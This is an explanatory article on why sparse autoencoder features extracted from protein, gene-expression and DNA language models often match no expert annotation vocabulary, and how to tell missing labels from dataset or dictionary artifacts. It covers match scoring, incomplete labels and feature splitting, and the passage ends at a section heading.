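# Neural network features that match no expert concept: telling new knowledge from artifacts

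## Features, expert vocabularies and what it means for them not to match

Neural networks trained on specialist data, such as protein sequences, gene activity in single cells or medical scans, form internal representations that no one designed. Interpretability researchers break these representations into *features*, each of which is a direction in the network's internal activity with a strength on each input. Researchers usually interpret a feature by comparing it with an *expert vocabulary*, a curated list of concepts that specialists already use. Many features match no entry. Some of these may mark real patterns that specialists have not noticed, and others may be artifacts of the data or the extraction method.

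An *unmatched feature* is one that does not pass the chosen matching threshold for any concept in the chosen vocabulary. One example is f/8386, which Simon and Zou (2024) extracted in *InterPLM* from ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. They compared it and thousands of other features with Swiss-Prot, a protein database whose annotations are maintained by human curators. An annotation is a database record that a concept applies to a given protein, gene, region or image. The feature fires on a hexapeptide beta helix, a stretch of protein in which a six-amino-acid pattern repeats many times while the chain winds into a column. This shape occurs in proteins with quite different functions, and Swiss-Prot has no annotation for it.

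But biologists do know the shape. NCBI's *Conserved Protein Domain Family LbetaH* (2008), a database entry from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, describes what appears to be the same fold. It has five turns, each with three imperfect copies of the pattern X-[STAV]-X-[LIV]-[GAED]-X, where each letter is an amino acid, X is any amino acid, and brackets list the alternatives at one position. Many of the proteins in this family are enzymes that transfer acyl groups, while others transport ions or help start protein synthesis. So f/8386 is unmatched relative to Swiss-Prot, and a researcher who had only Swiss-Prot could easily have mistaken it for a discovery.

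### What a protein language model learns

ESM-2 is a protein language model trained to predict randomly hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. It is given no labels for features such as binding sites or helices. But *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that a protein's sequence largely determines its structure, so a network can learn about structure as it gets better at predicting the hidden amino acids. For instance, two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, and a network that has stored this pairing can use one to predict the other. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mostly store such coupled patterns and have learned rather little of the underlying physics.

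This training matters for unmatched features because it rewards any pattern that helps with the guess, whether or not the pattern has a name. A catalytic site helps, and so might a peculiarity of the organisms that biologists happened to sequence most often.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

In the small version of ESM-2 that Simon and Zou studied, each of the six layers produces 320 numbers for every amino acid in a protein, one from each neuron. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things rather than standing for one concept.

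The usual explanation is *superposition*. If a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it can give each concept a direction in the 320-dimensional space instead of a neuron of its own. No more than 320 directions can stand at exact right angles to one another, but far more can do so approximately. Suppose that the activity x is a sum of concept directions dᵢ, each of length one, with strengths fᵢ. Projecting x onto the direction of concept j then gives

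x · dⱼ = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · dⱼ), with the sum over all i other than j.

The first term is the strength we want. The sum is interference from the other concepts, and it stays small as long as few concepts are present at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. But each neuron contributes to many directions, so its output is hard to interpret on its own.

Simon and Zou support their claim of superposition in ESM-2 by comparing counts. At most 46 neurons per layer clearly matched a Swiss-Prot concept, against up to 2,548 extracted features, and the number of distinct concepts rose from 15 to 143. The first difference is smaller in proportion, 14% of neurons against 25% of features, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. A control experiment is more informative. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, which destroys whatever it has learned, and extracted features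 in the same way. None of those features matched a biological concept in Swiss-Prot, so the matches depend on the trained weights and not only on the number of directions extracted.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied features from Geneformer, a network trained on gene-activity readings from about 30 million single cells. Kendiukhov compared the features in each layer with that layer's 50 main axes from singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the directions along which data vary most. Only 189 of 82,525 features lay close to an axis (a cosine above 0.7), and Kendiukhov takes the remaining 99.8% as confirmation of massive superposition. But the result mostly reflects the fact that there are far more features than axes. At most two mutually perpendicular directions can have a cosine above 0.7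 with the same axis, so 50 axes could match only about 100 of the 4,608 nearly perpendicular features in a layer, or about 2%.

### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. It is the most common tool for *dictionary learning*, which means rewriting a network's internal activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. The set is the dictionary. The autoencoder takes the activity x, computes a strength for every feature in its dictionary, and then rebuilds x from those strengths:

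x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the list of 320 numbers for one amino acid, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on x, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts the directions, the offset and the rule that computes the strengths until the rebuilt activity is close to x.

There are endless ways to rebuild 320 numbers from 10,240 features, and most would use thousands of features at once. A sparsity constraint narrows the choice. Simon and Zou add a penalty to the training loss, which becomes the squared reconstruction error plus λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|. This penalises each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ sets how heavily. Kendiukhov instead uses a *top-k rule*, which keeps the 32 largest feature strengths and sets the rest to zero. The research organisation Biohub also uses a top-k rule for its protein language model ESMC. The main dictionary in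 Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* has 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active at any amino acid.

Neither constraint uses biological information. Simon and Zou acknowledge that they optimise for sparsity in the hope that sparser features will be easier to interpret. They did use biological information later, to choose among the 20 autoencoders they had trained for each layer, keeping the one whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot concepts. An arbitrary dictionary from the same layer might well agree less with that vocabulary.

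### The vocabularies

Four vocabularies recur in this research, and they cover different things. The hexapeptide helix is a convenient test of the difference.

Swiss-Prot is the manually reviewed section of UniProtKB, the central database of protein sequences and their functions. The other section, TrEMBL, holds entries annotated by software, as *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* describes. Swiss-Prot had 573,661 entries in June 2025, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*. Many of its annotations mark particular positions in a sequence, such as an active site, a disulfide bond or a zinc finger, but none marks the hexapeptide helix. A protein language model's features also have a strength at each position, so researchers can compare them with the annotations position by position.

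Gene Ontology describes what gene products do. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* defines an ontology, in its simplest form, as terms from a controlled vocabulary with defined relations between them. Gene Ontology's three branches cover molecular function, the part of the cell where a product acts, and the wider biological process. Specific terms sit below general ones, as in an example from *DIAMOND2GO* where glycine dehydrogenase activity is a child of catalytic activity. The hexapeptide helix is a fold shared by proteins with unrelated jobs. A fold is not a function, a location or a process, so we would not expect even a complete Gene Ontology to include the hexapeptide helix.

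InterPro dates from 1999 and combines several databases of protein signatures, which are sequence patterns or statistical profiles that identify a family, a domain or a site. It does cover the repeat. According to its entry *Hexapeptide transferase, conserved site*, the repeats in the bacterial enzyme LpxA form a left-handed parallel beta helix.

CATH sorts protein domains by three-dimensional structure on four levels: class, architecture, topology and homologous superfamily. The helix's class is "mainly beta", its architecture is a three-sided solenoid, its topology is named after an acyltransferase, and its superfamily is called "Hexapeptide repeat proteins".

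Whether a feature counts as "unmatched" therefore depends on the vocabulary as much as on the feature, and some vocabularies are very small. The Eukaryotic Linear Motif database, a standard collection of short functional patterns, had only about 350 curated motifs as of 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Adding a motif is slow because experimenters have to locate protein regions that share a function and then align them. A dictionary of 16,000 features can have many that match no motif in the database, even if none of them is strange.

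### Two ways to match

When annotations have a position, researchers measure how much they overlap with a feature's activity. Simon and Zou scaled each feature's strength from 0 to 1 and used five cut-offs to turn it into yes-or-no maps of the protein. They scored each map from 0 to 1 on how well it agreed with the regions that Swiss-Prot annotates for a concept. The score falls when the feature fires outside those regions or misses them. A match needed a score above 0.5 in one set of 25,000 proteins and again in a second set of the same size.

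Simon and Zou used only part of Swiss-Prot, scoring features against 433 concepts that were common enough in their sample to test. They left out whole annotation types, including membrane-spanning regions, DNA-binding regions and sequence repeats. A feature that marked membrane-spanning regions perfectly would therefore have had no corresponding concept in the list.

Networks trained on gene activity need another method, because their inputs are genes and the vocabularies attach concepts to sets of genes. Researchers test for *enrichment*, which means that a term covers more of a feature's top genes than expected by chance. Kendiukhov tested the 20 genes on which each feature is strongest on average. Suppose a term covers 200 of 10,000 genes. Twenty genes drawn at random would include 0.4 of them on average, and the chance of drawing five or more is about 4 in 100,000. Kendiukhov computed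 such probabilities with Fisher's exact test and corrected for the large number of terms tested. The terms came from Gene Ontology's biological processes, two pathway databases (KEGG and Reactome), a database of protein interactions (STRING) and one of gene regulation (TRRUST). One Geneformer feature has *CDK1*, *CDC20*, *DLGAP5* and *PBK* among its top genes, and its enriched terms relate to cell division.

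Enrichment is looser than overlap scoring in one respect, because it counts a feature as annotated if a single term is significant. In the invented example above, 15 of the 20 top genes could have nothing to do with that term. Enrichment also ignores every gene below the top 20. Overlap scoring uses every position where the feature fires, but it penalises a feature that follows a real concept with different boundaries from the curators'.

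### How many features go unmatched

Under either method, non-matches are common.

| Network | Vocabulary | Features with a match | Share unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, best layer | 433 Swiss-Prot concepts | 2,548 of 10,240 | 75% |
| Geneformer, all 18 layers | five gene databases | 43,241 of 82,525 | 48% |
| scGPT, all 12 layers | five gene databases | 7,595 of 24,527 | 69% |

Simon and Zou's figure for ESM-2, 2,548 out of 10,240 features, is 25%, but they also write that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across layers. The lower figure may cover all layers together, and the higher one only the best layer. Double counting may also contribute. In their methods section, they count pairs of a feature and a concept that score above 0.5. If the 2,548 are pairs, a feature that matches two concepts is counted twice, and the number of distinct features would be lower.

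The later version of the study, in *Nature Methods*, has a different total. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026), in *From conservation scores to language models*, cite it for 2,309 matched features, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts, but do not explain the change. In a dictionary of 10,240 features, 2,309 would be 23%, which is closer to "less than 20%" but still above it. On any of these figures, about three quarters or more of the features match no concept.

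Kendiukhov used one procedure to measure the share of annotated features in both networks, 52% for Geneformer and 31% for scGPT, which makes the two rates only slightly easier to compare. Kendiukhov suggests that scGPT, which was trained on some 33 million cells, may have the lower rate because its input format uses continuous expression values where Geneformer uses ranks. But the Geneformer features came from a single cancer cell line, K562, and the scGPT features from immune, kidney and lung cells, so the gap cannot be attributed to the networks alone. Within Geneformer, the annotated share also varies with depth, from 59% in the first layer to 45% in the ninth.

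An audit that interprets a network through an expert vocabulary leaves out all these unmatched features, which are the majority in two of the three networks. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* concludes from its own case that working out what individual features mean still depends heavily on manual analysis by experts, so interpreting the unmatched features another way is slow.

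### Four explanations of a non-match

A feature can go unmatched because of a *missing label*, an annotation that is true but absent from the database. Sometimes the database has the concept, but curators have not attached it to a particular protein. In other cases, such as f/8386, the database has no label for the concept, although specialists know it and it appears in another resource. In both cases, the feature represents something biologists already knew.

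An *unrecognised regularity* is a real pattern in the domain for which experts have no concept yet. Unmatched features attract scientists because they may reflect such patterns. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) treats features that help to predict a protein's properties but have no known functional association as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. "Hypothesis" seems the right word, because the information that makes a feature useful for prediction can come from the biology or from the way somebody collected the data.

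A *dataset artifact* is a pattern that comes from how the data were collected, measured or sampled. Bulloni and colleagues write that in networks trained on DNA, features that match no known biology may capture genuine undocumented patterns, but also spurious correlations, such as biases in the training data's GC content (the proportion of the letters G and C in a stretch of DNA). The network has correctly learned a spurious correlation that is present in the dataset, but the correlation doesn't hold for the organisms.

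A *dictionary artifact* is a feature that results from the extraction method and corresponds to no distinct unit in the network. In Biohub's example, a small dictionary may have one feature that fires on all metal-binding sites, while a larger dictionary may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Biohub offers 30 dictionaries for a single layer of its largest model, with five sizes and six values of k, and the training procedure doesn't determine which of them divides the network's activity into the units the network actually uses. If a dictionary divides metal-binding sites in a way no biologist would, the resulting features may match no expert term even though the network represents nothing unusual. An autoencoder can also produce orderly features from a network that has learned nothing. Features from the scrambled version of ESM-2 matched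 no biological concept, but hundreds of them tracked individual types of amino acid.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same feature, partly because they concern different things. Whether a label is missing or a regularity is unrecognised depends on what experts know at the time, and the answer changes when somebody names the pattern. The two kinds of artifact concern where the feature came from. If a larger dictionary split f/8386 into one feature for the first turn of the helix and another for the last, each would have a missing label and might also be a dictionary artifact. A real but unnamed pattern may be prominent in a network because one group of bacteria is overrepresented in the training set. Ruling out a dictionary artifact, for example by finding the same feature in several dictionaries, does not rule out a dataset artifact, and finding no name for a pattern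 in any database is not evidence that the pattern is real.

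## When the concept is known but the label is missing

A missing label is the easiest of the four explanations to test. It takes a few searches in other databases, whereas ruling out an artifact takes new dictionaries or new data, and showing that an unrecognised regularity is real may take laboratory work. A missing label is also a likely explanation, because databases have gaps even for the organisms biologists know best. *Decoding functional proteome information in model organisms using protein language models* counts 1,012 proteins in baker's yeast and 9,158 in the worm *C. elegans* for which UniProt has no term from at least one of Gene Ontology's three branches.

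Sometimes the database has the label but the scoring rule fails to detect the match. It makes sense to check for this before searching elsewhere.

### What the scoring rule counts as a match

Simon and Zou score a feature against a concept with two quantities. Precision concerns individual residues, meaning the amino acids at particular positions in a protein:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of residues where the feature fires inside a region annotated with the concept, and FP (false positives) is the number where it fires outside one. Recall concerns whole domains, which here can be any annotated stretch:

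recall = annotated domains in which the feature fires at least once / all annotated domains

The final score is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both quantities are high.

Simon and Zou illustrate the mismatch between residues and domains with feature f/7653, which fires on two conserved positions in the domain that defines tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. The feature had perfect precision on the 45 tyrosine recombinases in their test set. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, so counting by residue gives a recall of only 0.011 and an F1 of about 0.02, which would have left the feature unmatched. Recall and F1 are both 1.0 when counted by domain, because the feature fires in all 45.

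The domain rule can still produce false non-matches. A match requires an F1 above 0.5, which means 1/precision + 1/recall must be below 4. A feature that fires in every annotated domain therefore needs a precision above one third, and a feature that never fires outside them needs a recall above one third. Suppose a feature fires in every domain of one kinase subfamily and nowhere else, and that subfamily makes up 30% of the annotated kinase domains. The feature's F1 is 0.46, so it goes unmatched, although any kinase specialist would recognise what it marks.

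Features that are broader than the available term can fall below the other limit, the one on precision. Simon and Zou found a cluster of three features that all matched the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of bacterial transport proteins. One was specific to that family and scored 0.998. The other two fired on beta barrels more generally and scored 0.793 and 0.611. If we assume a recall of 1, the lowest score corresponds to a precision of 0.44, not far above the limit. A somewhat more general barrel detector would have failed to match this label and needed a broader one.

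Cut-offs can also prevent a match. Simon and Zou's lowest cut-off above 0 is 0.15 of a feature's highest strength across 50,000 proteins. If one unusual protein activates a feature ten times as strongly as the rest, the feature's ordinary strength is 0.1 of the highest and passes only the cut-off of 0, which also lets in any weak background activity. A concept also had to occur in more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 residues of the validation set, so a feature that perfectly marked a motif annotated in eight proteins could have had nothing to match.

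A larger vocabulary solves only some of these problems. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins and reason about their function, uses 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. These concepts label 13.7% of the features in one of its dictionaries, compared with 1.1% in an untrained dictionary. The percentages can't be compared directly with Simon and Zou's because the network and the labelling rule differ, but most features in this dictionary remain unmatched even with a list about twenty times as long as theirs.

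In networks trained on gene activity, the short gene list causes similar trouble. Suppose again that a term covers 200 of 10,000 genes, and that six of them are in a feature's top 20. The chance of drawing six or more at random is about 2 in a million, so the term is significant. If four of the six lack the annotation, only two count. The chance of drawing two or more is about 6%, so the feature goes unmatched.

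Very broad terms can fail to reach significance even when the records are complete. If a term covers 2,000 of the 10,000 genes, a random list of 20 will contain four of them on average. A feature whose list contains ten has a p-value of about 0.003, which would probably not survive a correction for thousands of terms. So a feature that follows a broad process across hundreds of genes can look unannotated because 20 genes are too few to show the pattern.

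### How far incomplete labels can lower a score

When an annotation is missing, a correct activation looks like a false positive. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*. Boltz-1 is a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples) on its internal activity to tell which residues belong to a helix and which to a strand, the two most common local shapes of a protein chain.

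Jedryszek and colleagues scored the probes against two sets of labels. Swiss-Prot records helices and strands only where curators had experimental evidence, so most residues have no label. The other set came from DSSP, a program that uses a protein's three-dimensional structure to label every residue as helix, strand or coil. They ran DSSP on structures from the AlphaFold database, then looked up its labels for the residues that had counted as false positives against Swiss-Prot.

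| | F1 against DSSP labels | F1 against Swiss-Prot | Swiss-Prot false positives that DSSP confirms | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 0.85 | 0.41 | 90% | 36% |
| Strand | 0.83 | 0.33 | 61% | 10% |

The base rate is the share of all unannotated residues that DSSP assigns to the shape in question. For helices it is 36%, so a probe that fired at random outside the annotated helices would be "confirmed" 36% of the time. The observed rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%) is far higher, so most of the apparent helix errors were correct predictions that Swiss-Prot had no label for.

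The DSSP labels rest on predicted structures, so the choice of structure could explain part of the gap if AlphaFold and Boltz-1 disagreed about where the helices are. Jedryszek and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with Boltz-1's own structures, and the helix score changed by only 0.06 to 0.08. This control can't exclude errors that both networks share, but these are probably a minor problem for helices, which are among the easier structures to predict. The researchers also appear to have trained a separate probe on each set of labels, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.41 may come from training on incomplete labels as well as from scoring against them.

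These figures also describe supervised probes, and an SAE feature is likely to make more genuine errors. Against the DSSP labels, the best single SAE features scored 0.73 for helices and 0.51 for strands, while the probes scored 0.85 and 0.82. Helices are an extreme case, because almost every protein has them but Swiss-Prot records them only for some, so the 90% figure can't be assumed to hold for active sites or zinc fingers.

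Computed labels avoid the problem where they exist, since a program such as DSSP labels every residue. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) uses this approach to examine whether ESM-2's features correspond to local geometry at each residue. Most functional labels cannot be computed from a structure in this way.

### Correcting the precision

If we can estimate how many false positives are really true, we can correct the precision. Suppose that a feature fires on N residues and has a measured precision p. Then pN of those residues lie in annotated regions, and (1 − p)N count as false positives. If a share q of the false positives really do have the concept, another q(1 − p)N residues are correct. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the corrected precision:

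p' = p + (1 − p)q

A hypothetical feature has a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 0.9. Its F1 is 0.39, so it counts as unmatched. A curator checks a random sample of its false positives and finds that 60% are true positives with missing labels, so q = 0.6. The corrected precision is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. With the same recall, F1 rises to 0.79, well above the threshold for a match.

But recall may change, because the missing labels also belong in its denominator. Suppose the recall of 0.9 came from finding 90 of 100 annotated domains, and a complete database would add another 100, of which the feature finds 50. Recall then falls to 140 out of 200, or 0.7, and F1 is 0.70. Both Jedryszek and colleagues and *RumiFold* describe scores against incomplete annotations as lower bounds. This holds for precision if the existing annotations are correct, but F1 can fall if the feature misses enough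 of the newly labelled domains.

Researchers also have to estimate q from a random sample of the feature's own false positives, because checking only the strongest activations will probably give too high a value. They then need to compare q with the base rate. For helices in the Boltz-1 study, a q of 0.36 would have been no better than chance.

### Three follow-ups from InterPLM

Simon and Zou followed up individual false positives by hand. Feature f/939 fires on a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes that break down nucleotide-like molecules. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had the Swiss-Prot annotation for this motif. In the exception, B2GFH1, the sequence around the activated residue closely resembled the labelled motifs, and InterPro lists a Nudix motif. Feature f/436 fires on a span of about 80 residues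 in peptidase S1 domains, which belong to a family of protein-cutting enzymes. It also activated on a protein without the Swiss-Prot label, and InterPro lists the domain in that protein.

A missing label is the natural explanation in both cases. Simon and Zou cite InterPro only as evidence that the motif or domain is somewhere in the protein, which is weaker than confirming its exact position. The examples are also hand-picked, so they show that some false positives are missing labels but don't give a value for q.

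The interpretation of feature f/9046 is less certain. It fires on bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules, and most of the proteins that activate it have no annotated binding sites. One protein has annotated sites for UDP-GlcNAc, a sugar-carrying molecule, and for magnesium, each next to a residue on which the feature fires. Simon and Zou used this protein as a template and proposed sites at the corresponding places in the others. This assumes that the spacing between the residue where the feature fires and the binding site is the same across the family, which a single template can't establish. They say the proposed sites need further validation.

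The usual way to annotate a protein is to search for similar sequences with a tool such as BLAST and compare their labels. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether that search would have found the Nudix motif without f/939, and whether UniProt's automatic annotation already had it. If so, a much simpler tool could have supplied the label. The case would still show that f/939 detects the Nudix motif, but it would be a poor argument for using features to annotate proteins.

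### Searching for missing labels automatically

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, built a pipeline that does this kind of follow-up for a dictionary of 10,240 features. It first compares each feature with more than 20 annotation sources. Some of these have hierarchical codes, so a feature that is too broad for a specific term can still match a more general one. The pipeline then aligns the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a feature fires in different proteins, to see whether the feature marks the same shape each time. It also has a language model write a description of each feature.

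This procedure identified at least 491 missing topology labels in CATH. The evidence for each comes from the pipeline itself, which flags proteins that have a recognisable structural motif but lack the corresponding label. Silberg and colleagues describe the identification as automatic, so the 491 are best read as well-supported candidates rather than labels that curators have confirmed.

Structural alignment is in one way very direct evidence for a topology label, because the label describes shape and alignment compares shapes. But CATH assigns a topology to a whole domain, while the pipeline aligns the region around a feature's activity. Two domains can share a local piece, such as a helix followed by a loop, and still differ in their overall fold. A strong local match makes the label plausible, but comparing the complete domains would be a better test.

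*CATHe* describes a classifier that assigns protein domains to CATH superfamilies from a protein language model's internal representations, without extracting features. Its most reliable predictions, with an expected error rate below 0.5%, gave CATH labels to 4.62 million domains that had an entry in Pfam, a database of protein families, but none in CATH. The developers checked a subset of human domains by comparing their AlphaFold2 structures with known members of the predicted superfamily, which supported 90.86% of the predictions.

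The other 9% is much more than the expected error of 0.5%. Either the error estimate was too low for domains outside CATH, or the structural comparison missed some true relatives, for instance because the predicted structure was poor. We can't tell how much each contributed without a further check. A list of missing labels with no measured error rate needs at least a sample checked by hand, since even a classifier with a measured error rate leaves this much uncertainty.

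Silberg and colleagues also applied their features to metagenomic proteins, which researchers know only from DNA collected in the environment. They found 615 features, 6% of the dictionary, that marked consistently similar structures in these proteins. They used these features to match at least 8,077 of the proteins to characterised ones, which is useful for annotation. The remaining features did not show this consistency, though they may well be meaningful.

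### When a second database is independent evidence

InterPro's entry for the Nudix motif in B2GFH1 proves that biologists already know the motif, so f/939 does not represent something new. Whether this protein has a working Nudix motif is a separate question, and the entry is weaker evidence for that than it seems. InterPro's signatures and f/939 both rely on the sequence, and both may be detecting the same few conserved residues.

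We can put this more exactly. Let H be the claim that the label is true, A the feature's activation, and B the match in the second database. Then

odds(H given A and B) = odds(H given A) × P(B given A and H) / P(B given A and not H)

Suppose the feature alone gives odds of 9 to 1 that the label is true. If the database matches 90% of true cases and 10% of false ones, whether or not the feature fires, a match multiplies the odds by 9, to 81 to 1. But a misleading resemblance in the sequence could trigger both the feature and the database match. The database would then match almost every false case in which the feature fired, and a match would leave the odds near 9 to 1. Ten databases that use the same kind of similarity search would add little more evidence than one.

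Such overlap is common. According to *Decoding functional proteome information in model organisms using protein language models*, most automated function predictions are built on HMMER, a program that compares a sequence with statistical profiles of known families. Yet HMMER supplied labels for proteins that the automatic methods should already have covered. A missing label in UniProt therefore doesn't show that standard methods have failed on a protein. Running the standard search first is sensible, because a feature adds something for annotation only where that search finds nothing.

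A match can also be perfectly reliable yet carry no information about function. In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, Lindsey describes a screen of about 600 uncharacterised proteins from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. (Goodfire, an interpretability company, provided the automated platform that ran the experiments and drafted the post under the authors' review.) The screen started from ESM-2's representations of whole proteins rather than from sparse features. About 90 of the proteins looked new because they lay far from every protein with a known function.

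A sequence search then found a near-identical match for 94% of the 600 proteins. One is identical to FlhD, a well-studied regulator from *E. coli*, and had no label because the phage database didn't cover bacterial genes. But only about 10% of the matches supplied a specific function. In 82% of cases, the matching entry was itself "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical".

Lindsey concludes that the proteins in this sample are mostly not novel, which is fair if "novel" means absent from all databases. This doesn't mean biologists know what the proteins do, since for roughly three quarters of the sample (82% of 94%) the search ended at another unlabelled entry. The model's map was a poor guide to novelty in either sense. Only 7 of the 90 proteins it flagged were among the 32 with no relative in the sequence search.

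A protein's structure can provide evidence that sequence similarity does not. Of those 32 proteins, 6 had a predicted structure that resembled a known fold, and none had a convincing new fold. One of the six resembled a family of DNA-cutting enzymes, although it shared only about 18% of its sequence with the match. Predicted structures are only partly independent evidence, because they are derived from the sequence, often by a network trained on largely the same proteins. A structure solved by experiment or a laboratory assay of the protein's function would be more independent. A label that curators add in a later database release would also help if they based it on such data.

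### Evo 2's prophage feature

A feature of the DNA language model Evo 2 has been tested more widely than any of the protein features above. The model appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and later in *Nature* (Arc Institute, *Evo 2*, 2026). The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire trained on the activity of layer 26, using an even mix of genomes from organisms with and without cell nuclei (Goodfire, *Interpreting Evo 2*). To match the autoencoder's features with known concepts, Goodfire used Simon and Zou's F1 score with recall per domain.

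Feature f/19746 fires on prophages, which are phage genomes inserted into a bacterial chromosome. Evo 2's developers reported that it also fired on regions that geNomad, a program for finding viral sequences, had not marked as phage. These regions contained genes associated with prophages, such as those for integrases, which insert DNA into a chromosome. The developers saw this as a way to improve genome annotation and search for unexplored biological systems.

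The regions might be prophages with missing labels, but integrases are weak evidence for that, because other mobile pieces of DNA use similar machinery. f/19746 also fires on spacers, which are short fragments of phage DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. It kept firing when the developers replaced the spacers with scrambled sequences. They took this as a sign that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and has not merely memorised phage sequences. It also means that the feature can fire where there is no phage sequence, if the surroundings are right, which is another reason for caution.

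Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 prophages whose positions experts had annotated. They smoothed its activity along each genome, merged neighbouring peaks into candidate regions and compared these with the annotations. Their measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four kinds of outcome:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

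TN and FN are the true and false negatives. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The feature averaged 0.636, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680 and geNomad scored 0.794.

An average of 0.636 is quite good for a feature extracted without phage labels, but performance varied widely between genomes. In some, f/19746 fired cleanly on the prophages, while in others it had a noisy baseline or scattered activity unrelated to them. An activation outside the annotations is a promising candidate for a missing label if the feature is otherwise clean in that genome, but close to worthless if it is noisy. Good examples from *E. coli* don't show whether the feature will be clean in another genome.

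Lindsey and colleagues also reviewed by hand the genes in 305 regions that at least two of 17 models predicted to be prophages but that overlapped no annotated prophage. They classed 22 as likely phage, 92 as possible phage, 113 as having a weak phage signal, 47 as genomic islands or related mobile elements, and 31 as unlikely to be phage.

In the correction above, q would be 7% if we count only the likely phages and 37% if we include the possible ones, both well below the 90% for helices. These figures describe whole regions and a pool of models, so they are not an estimate for f/19746, but they are a better guide to unannotated prophage predictions than the Boltz-1 study is.

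Regions were more likely to be phages when many models agreed on them. Of the regions that at least ten models supported, nine were likely phages. *LAMBDA* gives the total number of such regions as 22, though the categories it lists add up to 27, so the share is between 33% and 41%. That is several times higher than 7%, but agreement among ten models is still far from proof. The models were trained on the same labelled phage and bacterial sequences, so they could make the same mistakes about other mobile elements.

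The expert annotations are also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues cite the 22 likely phages as evidence and describe their MCC scores as conservative. The annotations also depend on the tools and databases that curators had at the time, and the most accurate prophage tools search for similarity to known phage genes. A feature that detected an unfamiliar kind of phage would therefore be penalized for it, which could explain some of the 0.158 gap between f/19746 and geNomad. The noisy baseline in some genomes is harder to explain this way.

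Lindsey and colleagues suggest two reasons for the uneven performance. Evo 2 may lack the knowledge because it was trained on too little data from some groups of bacteria. Or the network may spread its prophage signal over many interacting neurons, and f/19746 may capture only part of it. In that case, the feature's failures in some genomes would mostly reflect the limits of what the autoencoder happened to extract, rather than gaps in what Evo 2 has learned.

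## When the feature is a product of the dictionary

The autoencoder can set the boundaries of any feature, as it may have done for f/19746, because training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features. If these two goals favour a direction, the dictionary will contain it even if the network doesn't treat it as a unit.

Biohub's example of metal-binding sites shows how this happens. In an invented and much simplified version, a protein network's activity is m + z at a zinc site, m + s at an iron-sulfur site and m + c at a calcium site. All metal sites share the direction m, while z, s and c are each specific to one kind of site. The four directions have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and the three kinds of site are equally common.

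### Splitting

A dictionary with room for only one metal feature does best with the average of the three activities, m + (z + s + c)/3. This feature fires equally strongly at every metal site, so it doesn't distinguish between the metals.

A larger dictionary can reconstruct the activity exactly in two ways. It can have the four features m, z, s and c and use two at each site, or it can have three features along m + z, m + s and m + c and use one. Under the penalty in Simon and Zou's training loss, two features of strength 1 add 2λ to the loss. A single feature along m + z adds only 1.41λ, because its direction has length 1, so its strength is √2. Under a top-k rule, the single feature takes up one of the k places instead of two. Both constraints favour the three specific features, so the general metal feature disappears from the dictionary although the network still has the direction m.

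This is *feature splitting*, which can produce unmatched features on its own. Suppose the vocabulary has a single entry for metal binding, which the general feature matched perfectly. Each specific feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of one third, so its F1 is exactly 0.5, just short of a match. Splitting has replaced one matched feature with three unmatched ones, although the network has not changed.

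*A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting with classifiers limited to k features. If F1 jumps when k rises by one, several features share the concept. For metal binding, F1 would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 to 1.0 as k goes from one to three. The paper applies this test to Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's language model Gemma 2, using the first letter of a word as the concept. F1 for "L" jumped when k rose from one to two, while F1 for "N" barely changed.

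Dictionaries for protein models contain groups of features that look like the result of splitting. Simon and Zou describe three features that fire on neighbouring parts of the binding site in kinases. One responds most strongly to a helix and strand just before the catalytic loop, and the others to regions close to the loop. Each also responds strongly to the examples that most activate the other two. The features alone don't show whether ESM-2 represents these parts separately or the dictionary has split a single representation of the whole site.

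### Absorption

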